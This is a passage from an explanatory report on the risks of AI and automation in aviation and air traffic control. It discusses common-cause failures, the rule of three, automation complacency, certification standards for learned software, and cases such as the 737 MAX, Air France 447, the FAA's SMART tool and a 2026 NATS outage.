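which is roughly fifty times higher. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one fault defeats several safeguards at once.

The natural response is to add another monitor, but that hardly helps if the new one has the same weakness.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Accident rate |
|---|---|
| One monitor, fully independent | 1 in 100 million hours |
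| One monitor, 5% shared faults | 1 in 2 million hours |
| Two monitors, both defeated by the same 5% | 1 in 2 million hours |
| One monitor, 1% shared faults | 1 in 9 million hours |

The second monitor lowers the rate by less than 2%, while reducing the shared faults from 5% to 1% lowers it by almost 80% with no extra equipment.

The effect is even larger in an example from Stamatelatos and colleagues. If three identical parts each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 1 in a billion. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, the chance is 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

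The assumed 5% is reasonable for hardware. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) estimates that about 1% to 10% of failures are shared in well-designed duplicate equipment, and uses 5% as its realistic case. A monitor that works on a different principle should share fewer failures than a duplicate. Two AI systems may share more, since they may have learned from similar data and fail on the same cases. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) considers two steps in an AI security system that each fail 5% of the time. Both would fail once in 400 attempts if they were independent, but with the measured correlation both fail about once in 60. Writing the software twice doesn't guarantee independence either. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* disputes the assumption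 that separately written programs fail independently.

Shared faults are often hard to see on a list of safeguards. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft with lithium-ion batteries, and valves and fans to clear smoke if a battery malfunctioned. When one did, the unit that powered the smoke system also shut down, so the valves couldn't move. The manufacturer had expected the batteries to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

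One remedy is to separate protection from everyday control. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, the ATLAS experiment has a control system for normal running and a separate safety system that can put the equipment into a safe state by itself. Sakharov (2026) explains in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* that the safety system can override normal operation. A fault in the control software therefore doesn't necessarily disable the protection, although a fault in a shared power supply or sensor still could.

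### What a clean record proves

The rule of three helps assess the common objection that a scenario like this has never happened. After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per hour. At that rate, one would expect three failures in n hours, and the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or about 5%. At a higher rate, the chance would be even smaller.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons who see a report of zero complications. If 300 operations go by without complications, the true complication rate could still be as high as 1 in 100.

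The rule requires very long tests for rare accidents. Running for 10,000 failure-free hours only suggests a failure rate below about 3 in 10,000 per hour. To support a claimed rate of 1 in 100 million per hour, the airliner's software would need 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years on one aircraft flying without a break. Aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight hour, would take ten times as long. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that no practical amount of testing can establish such low rates for life-critical software.

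Testing the links separately takes much less time. If the software runs for 30,000 hours without a harmful command, that supports the figure of 1 in 10,000. If the monitor catches all 3,000 errors that testers plant, that supports 1 in 1,000. But multiplying these figures assumes that the links are independent, and planted errors won't reveal a shared fault unless a tester thinks of it. Real errors are a better test of independence. If the monitor caught 60 genuine harmful commands in a row, it would probably be missing fewer than 5% of them. Collecting 60 would take about 600,000 hours, which is four months for 200 aircraft flying around the clock.

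The rule can overstate risk because it gives an upper bound rather than an estimate, and the true rate may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. The rule can also understate risk because it assumes that future hours will resemble past ones. A software update or a new route with different weather can break that assumption. Retraining a learned system in effect creates a new one, so hours on the old version count for less.

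### Why a person is a weaker backup than they seem

The example assumes that pilots catch nine out of ten harmful commands that get past the monitor, which may be too high. People who watch a reliable machine come to expect it to work and check it less, which researchers call automation complacency. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes the resulting trade-off, in which more automation improves routine performance but people become much worse at noticing and handling its failures.

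They also lose practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". As *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises her argument, automation leaves people with the hardest job, watching for the unexpected, while eroding the skill they need for it. Research on airline pilots, which *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites, found that flight deck automation eroded their fine-motor flying skills, which affects how well they can recover the aircraft after taking over. The research doesn't show how often pilots notice a problem, so it can't be used to check the 1 in 10 figure.

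An alert person may still misunderstand what is happening. In 2014 a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, exploded while operators were restarting it. Leveson explains that the operators had no training in starting up the plant and no display of how fast the temperature was rising. They expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart and thought the reactor was warming too slowly, so they added heat.

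People can have too little time to step in. At Warsaw, the crew went nine seconds without reverse thrust while the runway was running out, and they could not override the software. If the pilots in the invented example have no time to act, they miss every command instead of 1 in 10, and the rate with 5% shared faults rises tenfold, to about 1 in 200,000 hours. The rate is almost the same if they have plenty of time but the shared fault misleads them too, for instance because their displays use the same iced-up sensor.

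People can still improvise when something happens that no designer foresaw, as controllers did during the November ground stop when they landed the aircraft already in the air. The controllers had working equipment, time and a skill they use every day, while a person who only watches a screen may have none of these.

### Five questions for every sector

The same questions apply to an aircraft, a ship, a phone network or a cold store.

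1. What authority does the AI have, in practice as well as on paper?
2. How long is there to intervene? The time has to be enough for a person to notice the problem, understand it and act. An aircraft near the ground may allow seconds, while a warming cold store may allow hours.
3. Is the backup independent? It may share a sensor, a power supply, training data, a supplier or a maintenance crew with the system it is supposed to back up.
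4. Is there a safe state? Aircraft on the ground can stay there, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying until it can land.
5. Can the same fault strike everywhere at once? A fault in one machine usually causes a local accident. A fault in software that thousands of machines share, sometimes across several sectors, can leave nobody with a working spare.

Leveson and Thomas give a small example that involves the last two questions. A rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. A disabled car is safe in a car park, but ferries moved the cars with their engines off, so the device disabled them all, and the ferries could not unload until enough tow trucks arrived.

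## Aircraft: could software that learns crash a plane?

No airline is publicly known to carry passengers on an aircraft like the imaginary one in the failure chain, whose learned software could move the controls. But companies are testing parts of such a system on smaller aircraft, and some want to remove pilots from the cockpit. The scenario worth testing is that a learned system that can change the flight path gives a wrong command, and the crew, if there is one, cannot correct it in time.

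### Where learned software flies now

Ordinary autopilots and the systems that land airliners in fog follow fixed rules. The nearest thing to a learned system in an airliner's cockpit is probably ACAS X, a new standard for the equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) describes it as using risk models "developed through machine learning". That description is a little generous, because the designers had a computer work out the best advice for a vast number of simulated encounters and stored the results in a table, which does not change in flight. Pilots usually carry out the advice themselves, although some Airbus autopilots can do it for them. Europe still had to change its rules to allow the airliner version, according to the *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026)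 from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the FAA's counterpart.

Emergency landing systems are less like AI than they seem. Garmin's Autoland, for example, is conventional automation, though it has complete authority over the aircraft. After a passenger presses a button, it can choose an airport, broadcast radio announcements, land and stop the engine. The FAA first approved it in 2020 for a small Piper aircraft. In December 2025, it landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure, its first use in a real emergency.

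Machine-learning software has controlled aircraft in experiments. In 2020 Airbus finished a project in which an A350 airliner taxied, took off and landed using image recognition, with test pilots on board. The US Air Force has let such software fly a modified F-16 in mock dogfights, with safety pilots on board.

The company closest to selling something similar is Merlin, a Boston start-up that has fitted its Merlin Pilot system to a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft often used for cargo. *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (Ryan, 2026) describes two components. A flight control computer directs the aircraft's path, and a machine-learning system interprets spoken instructions from air traffic control and can turn a heading, altitude or speed into a command for that computer. A misheard number could therefore change where the aircraft goes. Pilots normally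 repeat an instruction so that the controller can catch mistakes. Merlin's system also generates spoken replies, so a controller could catch its errors in the same way, provided the reply contains the same number as the command.

AIN (2026) reported that New Zealand's aviation regulator accepted the test evidence for both components in August, leaving them one stage short of final compliance. Merlin (2026) also announced that it had agreed with the regulator on what evidence the language processing would need, but the company still has to produce that evidence.

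The flight record is short. Merlin (2023) reported 18 test flights and just over 66 flight hours from a trial in Alaska. Even if nothing went wrong in that time, the rule of three would put the failure rate only below about one per 22 flight hours. Merlin now counts hundreds of autonomous flights, still very few by the standards of airline safety.

US Africa Command is paying Merlin $500,000 for the next step, a demonstration of a medical evacuation in Morocco early in the fiscal year that began in October. Ryan (2026) reports in *Merlin To Test Autonomous Caravan for Military Casualty Evacuations* that the Caravan will have no pilot on board and no continuous control from the ground, and that it is supposed to keep to its authorised route if communications fail. The team will only simulate loading the patients.

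Merlin plans to start with a human safety pilot in large cargo aircraft. New Atlas' *Autonomous aviation system aims for pilot-free cargo aircraft* calls this stage an "advanced cognitive co-pilot", the kind of language the FAA's roadmap advises against. The FAA is concerned that a pilot who thinks of the system as a colleague may expect it to fail as a colleague would.

Proposals to fly airliners with fewer pilots have made less progress. The more modest version leaves one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. AVweb's *Merlin Plans Autonomy System For Large Cargo Aircraft* reports that, according to EASA's research, this arrangement could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe with current cockpits. In the US, a congressional report directed that FAA funds not support smaller cockpit crews on scheduled airlines. Reducing crews is a shorter process for small cargo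 aircraft, because some are already allowed to fly with one pilot.

### The safeguards in an ordinary airliner

Engineers first assess how bad each possible failure would be. European and American guidance for large aircraft sorts failures into five classes and limits how often the worst may happen.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|---|
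| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Crew badly overloaded, a few people killed or seriously hurt | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The figure of one in a billion has a rough but sensible origin. Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, of which about a tenth came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and they assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures to share the allowance. So

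1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1 billion per hour.

The figure of 100 was a guess, and the target applies to each type of catastrophic failure separately. An airliner that exactly met the target for all 100 could still have a catastrophic failure once in 10 million hours. Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however rare that failure is.

Since testing cannot confirm a failure rate of one in a billion, the industry judges software by how carefully it was developed. The standard is DO-178C, whose five levels correspond to the five classes of failure. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A, 30 of them with an independent check, and 26 at Level D. Traceability is central to the standard. Developers must link every requirement to particular lines of code and to tests, and every line of code back to a requirement, so that a reviewer can find both missing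 functions and functions that nobody asked for.

Suppose the autopilot is required to disconnect if two airspeed readings differ by more than 20 knots for one second. A reviewer can point to the lines of code that compare the readings and count the second. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. These checks give good evidence that the code meets the requirement, but no evidence that 20 knots was the right number.

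Dissimilar computers provide further protection. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight control computer with different processors from different manufacturers. Each computer has one channel that issues commands and another, with separately written software, that checks them. The Boeing 777 has three different processors inside each of its three main flight computers. A chip defect or coding error is therefore unlikely to affect every computer, although they all depend on the same requirements and can receive the same bad sensor data.

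Designers also limit what the software may command. On an Airbus in its normal mode, the computers keep bank, pitch and the load on the wings within set limits. Pilots can also disconnect an autopilot or override it with the controls. These safeguards reduce the harm from a wrong command but don't eliminate it. In October 2008 a sensor unit on a Qantas A330 sent data with false spikes in the wing's angle to the air, and a gap in the filtering logic let some through. The flight computers pitched the nose down so sharply that at least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt. The aircraft was at 37,000 feet and lost about 650 feet before the crew recovered, so everyone survived, but the same command at 300 feet would probably have been fatal.

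The last safeguard is the two pilots that US rules require on every scheduled airline flight. They can disagree with the automation and with each other, and one can land if the other falls ill. Automation complacency makes them monitor less reliably than their training suggests, but removing one would also remove a check on the other.

### Why a neural network does not fit

A neural network, the usual kind of learned software, turns an input such as a camera image into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers that training adjusts are called weights. An engineer can write a requirement for the whole network, for example that its height estimate must be accurate to within ten feet when the aircraft is below 500 feet, but nobody can write one for an individual weight. The FAA's roadmap describes this as a broken link, because the designer cannot derive the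 detailed requirements from the general ones or check that the detailed requirements cover the general ones.

The code that does the arithmetic is short and easy to trace, and conventional methods still work for it, but it could pass every Level A check while the weights were dangerously wrong. Measuring how much of the code has run during testing doesn't help much either, since in a simple network, processing one photograph of a runway can run nearly all of it. To analyse failures, engineers normally list how each part could misbehave and what would happen next, but the FAA warns that they may not be able to identify a network's odd behaviour in advance.

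Testing on many examples can fill some of this gap. If a network guided a million independent test approaches without a dangerous error, the rule of three would give an upper bound on its error rate of about three in a million approaches. At one approach per flight hour, that bound is still about 3,000 times the target for catastrophic failures.

An engineer could still use a network by letting it suggest a flight path and having a simple conventional monitor reject any path that is too low or too steep. But the monitor would need its own source of height data, and pilots or other automation would have to take over when it rejected a path.

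### What the regulators have proposed

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels by how much it leaves for people to do. Level 0 gathers and analyses information without a direct link to decisions. Level 1 assists a person, and Level 2 makes decisions or acts under human oversight. Level 3 can operate with little or no human intervention. The imaginary airliner's height software would be Level 2 if the pilots had a realistic chance to override it, and Merlin's pilotless Caravan looks like Level 3.

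EASA's substitute for tracing every line is called learning assurance. In its 2024 guidance, EASA applied parts of the method to several cases, including a camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway. For a system like that, the steps are roughly these:

1. Define the conditions in which the system may operate, such as the types of runway, distances, light and weather.
2. Collect and label images that cover those conditions, including the unusual combinations.
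3. Train the network and test it on images that its developers kept separate.
4. Check that it still performs as well on the aircraft's own computer.
5. Watch for inputs outside the agreed conditions and for declining performance in service.

The method bases the safety argument on the training data instead of the code. This is progress, because missing dusk images are easier to notice than a bad weight in the model. Its weak point is the second step, which depends on someone thinking to include dusk. A training set can contain 50,000 landings and still have none with low sun on a wet runway.

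The rules that would make this binding are unfinished. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, with general standards for Levels 1 and 2. A second proposal will apply them to particular parts of aviation. EASA's safety plan scheduled consultation on the second proposal for 2026 and the first decisions for 2027. But the second proposal had not appeared by September, when Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) that EASA still had to respond to comments on the first.

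The FAA has chosen to go more slowly and use its existing rules. Its roadmap recommends trying AI where a failure would do little harm, learning from individual projects, and only then moving to more critical functions. It also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once installed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Learned AI can be approved one version at a time, but the FAA treats learning AI as a research topic because the software may change during a flight and no longer match the version the regulator approved.

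Engineers from industry and the regulators are writing a shared technical standard, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. Slides from the two bodies responsible, SAE International and EUROCAE, show that the draft is cautious (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). It covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards. It leaves out information security and human factors, and developers may not use it for anything above Level C. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments.

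| Document | What it would cover | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | General standards for Levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March 2026, responses pending in September |
| EASA's second proposal | Rules for particular parts of aviation | Not yet published in September 2026 |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 03 | Level 3 and software that learns by trial and error | Draft, comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
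| FAA roadmap | Principles and research plans, no binding rules | Version I, 2024 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Fixed, supervised learning up to Level C | Draft, publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

The joint standard's date had slipped from June, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, so there is no agreed way to approve a learned system whose failure alone could crash an airliner. A manufacturer could still negotiate a special approval, as Merlin is doing for a small aircraft, but it would have to persuade a regulator without a finished standard to rely on. Weitering (2024) noted in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that EASA, in its roadmap, expected fully autonomous airliners only around 2050, while the FAA gave no dates.

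AI may affect airline safety sooner by helping people write the software and the safety paperwork. One finalist in a competition EASA held in September helps engineers with certification requirements. The FAA holds companies responsible for their evidence however they produce it, and EASA wants approval for any tool whose output nobody fully and independently checks. Both positions are sensible. The danger is that one AI model misreads a requirement and then writes both the code and the tests to match the misreading. The code would pass, and the records linking it to the requirement would show no error.

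### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The safeguards for ordinary software are strict, but they failed on the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Both crashes involved MCAS, a flight control function that Boeing added because the 737 MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. MCAS was conventional automation, not AI, and it moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down if the wing met the air at too steep an angle.

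MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle sensors and did not check it against the other. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. The software repeatedly pushed the nose down, more than 20 times in all, and the captain kept pulling it back up with the electric trim switch. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor that moved the tail, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

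Boeing originally limited MCAS to moving the tail 0.6 degrees at a time, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during development. MCAS could also repeat its command after each correction, so the limit on a single command did little to limit the total movement.

Boeing also underrated the hazard of an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight. It classed this as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. A congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. The NTSB found that Boeing had tested the unwanted movement without the other warnings that a broken angle sensor sets off. In the real cockpits, the control column was shaking and the speed and height readings did not match. The Lion Air pilots had probably never heard of MCAS, because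 Boeing had left it out of their manual.

These mistakes reinforced one another. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited a design that depended on one sensor. Oversight was also weak. Boeing employees did much of the approval work on the FAA's behalf, and important people at the FAA did not know how powerful MCAS had become. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. The revised software compares both sensors, acts only once for each event, and cannot overpower the pilots' control column.

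The MAX crashes are good evidence that a certified airliner can carry software with too much authority, and that regulatory approval alone is a weak reason to think a specific feature is safe. They aren't evidence that learned software is more dangerous than ordinary software. A learned version of MCAS would probably have been safer than the version that flew if it had compared two sensors and acted only once, but it could have been just as deadly if it had relied on one sensor.

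The MCAS case exposes a problem with the draft standard for AI. The standard caps AI at Level C, which is reassuring only if manufacturers classify failures correctly. Level C is normally for software whose failure would be rated "major", the rating Boeing gave MCAS in normal flight. A learned system whose failure was misjudged in the same way could be allowed under the cap. Before accepting a rating, regulators should therefore test in a simulator, with all the alarms sounding, whether pilots respond as the manufacturer assumed.

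### When the automation hands back control

Air France Flight 447 crashed although its automation gave no dangerous command. The Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its three airspeed probes at nearly the same time, a common-cause failure. The autopilot disconnected, as designed, and the stall protection stopped working. One co-pilot pulled the nose up and kept it there for most of the remaining time. The aircraft climbed, stalled, and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

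The speed readings recovered within about a minute, so the crew had a flyable aircraft and several minutes to save it, but they didn't understand what was happening. The stall warning added to the confusion. It stopped when the measured speed dropped too low for the computers to accept, and it sounded again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. Crews on other flights had lost their airspeed readings in much the same way and kept control, so handing control back to the pilots can work, but it is a poor plan for the worst moments of a flight.

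This matters for learned systems because recognising unfamiliar conditions is part of EASA's method. A network that correctly detects weather outside its training still has to hand control to a pilot or to other automation. The pilot may have done little flying for hours, or may have been asleep in the crew rest area two minutes earlier. On an aircraft with no pilot, the other automation should preferably be as simple and well tested as an emergency landing system, with sensors that don't all fail together. Merlin's sensor suite includes satellite navigation, inertial guidance and radar, which should help if interference blocks the satellite signals.

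### How plausible is the scenario?

The five questions have quite different answers for the airliners that fly today and for aircraft with fewer pilots.

| Question | Airliner with two pilots today | Aircraft with one pilot or none |
|---|---|---|
| What authority does the AI have? | Mostly advice | In Merlin's system, spoken instructions can become flight commands |
| How long is there to intervene? | Minutes in the cruise, seconds near the ground | The same, but perhaps nobody is ready or able to act |
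| Is the backup independent? | Mostly, though sensors can share a fault | It depends on separate monitors and sensors |
| Is there a safe state? | Only after landing | Only after landing, which may need to be automatic |
| Can the fault strike everywhere at once? | Yes, every aircraft of a type can share it | Yes, but the fleets are still small |

A fault shared by a whole fleet usually needs something to trigger it, such as a broken sensor, so the aircraft don't all crash on the same day. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were more than four months apart. A gap like that gives regulators a chance to ground the fleet after the first crash, but they didn't do so in 2018.

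Learned software is very unlikely to crash one of today's airliners, because it isn't connected to the controls. The chance that it causes a fatal airline crash in 2027 is probably well below one in 10,000. An error in conventional flight software is a more realistic worry and has already killed hundreds of people. If regulators approved a learned system at Level A or B, or airline flights with one pilot in the cockpit, that would be a good reason to raise the estimate.

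Learned software could realistically crash a small cargo or military aircraft. An aircraft controlled by such software will probably crash somewhere in the next ten years, because test aircraft do crash and companies are only starting to remove the pilots. The crash might kill nobody, or a few people on board or on the ground. The crash of a pilotless airliner could kill hundreds, but regulators would first have to approve the aircraft, and they have no finished method for doing so. If they did approve one, the most likely cause of a disaster would be a mistake like Boeing's, in which people give the software too much authority and assume that somebody will correct it in time.

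## Air traffic control: could AI cause a collision or ground all flights?

AI could endanger an airliner without being connected to the plane's controls, because pilots normally go where air traffic controllers send them. People who worry about this usually mix two scenarios. In the collision scenario, AI guidance puts two aircraft on course to hit each other. In the shutdown scenario, a software fault leaves controllers unable to handle normal traffic, so flights stop.

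A shutdown is far easier to cause than a collision. One fault in a critical computer can be enough, because controllers respond to almost any serious fault by cutting traffic. A collision requires wrong guidance and then the failure of several separate safeguards within a few minutes. Ordinary software faults and damaged cables have caused repeated shutdowns since 2023, but there is no known case of AI guidance causing two airliners to collide.

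### What AI does in air traffic management now

AI in this field mostly forecasts traffic and suggests plans. Air Space Intelligence, the company behind the FAA's SMART tool, had already made software for the staff who plan flights at Alaska Airlines and other carriers, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Project Bluebird, a British research partnership that includes the air traffic control company NATS, has built AI agents that direct simulated aircraft through a digital copy of English airspace. No country is known to let such an agent instruct real airliners.

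SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) is part of a larger system called Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), which the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes as the new technological backbone of the agency's command centre. FMDS estimates how much traffic is coming and how much the airspace can handle. SMART uses those estimates to recommend changes to schedules and routes, mostly before aircraft depart. For example, if a storm is going to halve the number of flights an airport can accept at 5 p.m., SMART might recommend that some flights to that airport leave later.

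Pope (2026) reports in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* that when FAA specialists send a recommendation to the command centre, the centre passes it to the facilities that handle the affected airspace, and local managers decide whether to act. A controller still gives the pilots their instructions. These reviews guard against absurd recommendations, but they are weaker against a plausible one based on a bad forecast, because the reviewers may have no better forecast to compare it with.

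The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 for flights at the three main Washington-area airports. By the time it extended the tool nationwide on 10 November, SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, fewer than four a day, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. This is far too few flights to establish much about safety. Even if none of the reroutes caused a problem, we could be 95% confident only that the true rate of problems was below one in 60, by the statistical rule of three.

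### What the critics said

On the day SMART launched, Don Beyer, the Democratic congressman whose district includes Reagan National Airport, called for the FAA to suspend it. He said the agency should not use his constituents as "guinea pigs", according to Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*. He had learned that the FAA had neither consulted controllers on the design nor trained them to use the tool. The controllers' union told WWNO that it had played no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART, so it could not judge the tool's effects.

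The union did not oppose the idea itself. AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* reported that in April its president, Nick Daniels, had said the country lacked a system to help manage the airspace "before the day even begins". Dave Riley, a retired controller with more than 20 years at the FAA, wasn't worried about SMART going rogue, because people would still keep the aircraft apart. He doubted it would do much about the shortage of thousands of controllers.

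House Democrats fear that SMART might invent safety-critical information, FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reported in October. That risk applies mainly to language models, whereas the FAA describes SMART as predictive software. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it "dumb AI", according to Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, but such software can still make bad forecasts.

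The critics' best point is about testing. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that the FAA expanded SMART nationwide 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. At the House hearing on 1 December, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the agency was still validating the tool with airlines. When a congressman asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford mentioned an embedded safety officer and the tool's separation from controllers' systems, but gave no benchmarks. The separation is a good answer to the fear that SMART could steer aircraft, but it doesn't show whether the tool's forecasts are any good.

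Lawmakers also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who objected to the pace of the rollout, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. The FAA declined to comment. If the reports are true, the retaliation is a bigger concern than invented information, because those employees are the most likely to notice a dangerous recommendation.

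SMART would most plausibly contribute to a collision by overloading a controller. Suppose it predicts that a gap in a line of storms will stay open, managers send 20 flights towards the gap, and the gap closes. The controller has to turn all 20 at short notice and may not notice that two are converging. The same thing can happen without AI. Bedford told the hearing about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and forced 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. SMART would therefore increase the danger only if managers trusted its forecasts too much or if those forecasts were worse than the current ones.

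### The layers against a mid-air collision

Planning is the first layer of protection. Schedules, routes and assigned altitudes keep most aircraft well apart before anyone has to intervene. SMART affects only this layer.

Controllers normally keep aircraft at cruising altitude at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If two aircraft seem likely to get too close, a conflict alert appears on the controller's screen. The alert helps if the controller's attention lapses, but it uses the same surveillance data as the rest of the screen, so errors in that data can affect both.

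The onboard collision avoidance system is much more independent. Equipment on each airliner sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. If a collision looks likely, the system tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Pilots are supposed to follow it even when a controller tells them otherwise. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the system can detect a conflict in the time between two updates of the controller's radar. In July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, a controller told a Russian airliner to descend while its onboard system was telling the crew to climb. The crew obeyed the controller and hit a cargo jet whose pilots were following their own system's instruction to descend, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft.

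The last defence is the pilots' eyesight, which is unreliable at high speed. According to FAA guidance, a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and get out of the way. In that time, two jets flying towards each other at 450 knots each would close a gap of just over three nautical miles.

| Layer | What it depends on | If the ground network fails |
|---|---|---|
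| Planned separation | Flight plans, flight data computers, network | Existing plans still help, but changes take much longer |
| Controller | Radar, radio, network | Badly weakened or lost |
| Conflict alert | The controller's surveillance data, and radio to pass on the warning | Probably lost as well |
| Onboard system | Working transponders on both aircraft | Keeps working |
| Pilots' eyes | Visibility and time | Keep working |

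If an AI controller turned two aircraft towards each other, the conflict alert and the onboard collision avoidance systems should both detect the danger, because the bad instruction wouldn't affect the data they use. The result would most likely be a near miss. Bad data, particularly from a transponder, would be more dangerous, since controllers' screens, conflict alerts and onboard systems all use transponder replies. Over Brazil in September 2006, a business jet whose transponder had stopped transmitting collided with a Boeing 737, killing all 154 people on the airliner. Controllers had lost reliable information about the jet's altitude, and neither aircraft's collision avoidance system gave a warning.

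### How the layers failed over Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National, killing 67 people. AI had no part in it. The NTSB put much of the blame on how the FAA had arranged the airspace, so Common Dreams is a little misleading when it sums up the board's conclusion as a chain of human errors.

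The helicopter route had been poorly planned long before that night. It ran beneath the approach to one of the runways, and in places an aircraft on a normal approach would pass only about 75 feet above it. The Black Hawk was also flying nearly 100 feet above the route's 200-foot limit. Its crew probably didn't know, because their altimeter could read too low.

One controller in the tower was handling both helicopters and airliners. The helicopter crew said they could see the jet and asked to keep clear of it themselves, a procedure called visual separation, and the controller agreed. The crew were looking through night-vision goggles at a background of city lights and were probably watching the wrong aircraft. A conflict alert sounded in the tower. The controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but they probably missed part of the message because they were pressing their own transmit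 button.

The jet's collision avoidance system announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the impact. It gave no instruction to climb or descend because it is designed not to that close to the ground. The NTSB found that equipment for receiving other aircraft's position broadcasts could have given the jet's pilots almost a minute's warning.

Darkness and low altitude weakened several layers of protection at once, and visual separation relied mostly on the weakest one to keep the aircraft apart. The FAA also had plenty of warning. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner near Reagan National came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically.

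The clearest link so far between AI and mid-air collisions is that AI has helped to find places where one might happen. After the collision, the FAA used "AI-enabled tools" to look for other airports with similar traffic, Bedford told a Senate committee. It found a "structural reliance on visual separation" in places where that was not enough, and in March 2026 it suspended the use of visual separation between helicopters and airplanes around busy airports.

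### How Britain's flights stopped in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, controllers at the centre that handles high-altitude traffic over England and Wales lost some of their live flight data. They could still see aircraft on radar and talk to pilots, according to NATS's preliminary report (NATS, 2026). But they had to hand aircraft over to neighbouring centres manually, which takes longer, so NATS cut the number of flights to keep the work manageable.

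Khaleej Times' *Air traffic control issue at major UK airports* (2026) reports the tracking site Flightradar24's early count of 1,300 cancelled flights. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which measures the cost of computer failures, later estimated 1,800 cancellations and 450,000 passengers affected, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m*.

Two days after the failure, the South African newspaper The Citizen published an editorial headlined *UK air traffic chaos raises alarm bells about rogue AI threat* (2026). Nobody had published a cause by then. On the day of the failure, NATS's chief executive, Martin Rolfe, had told Sky News that the company did not yet know exactly what had gone wrong.

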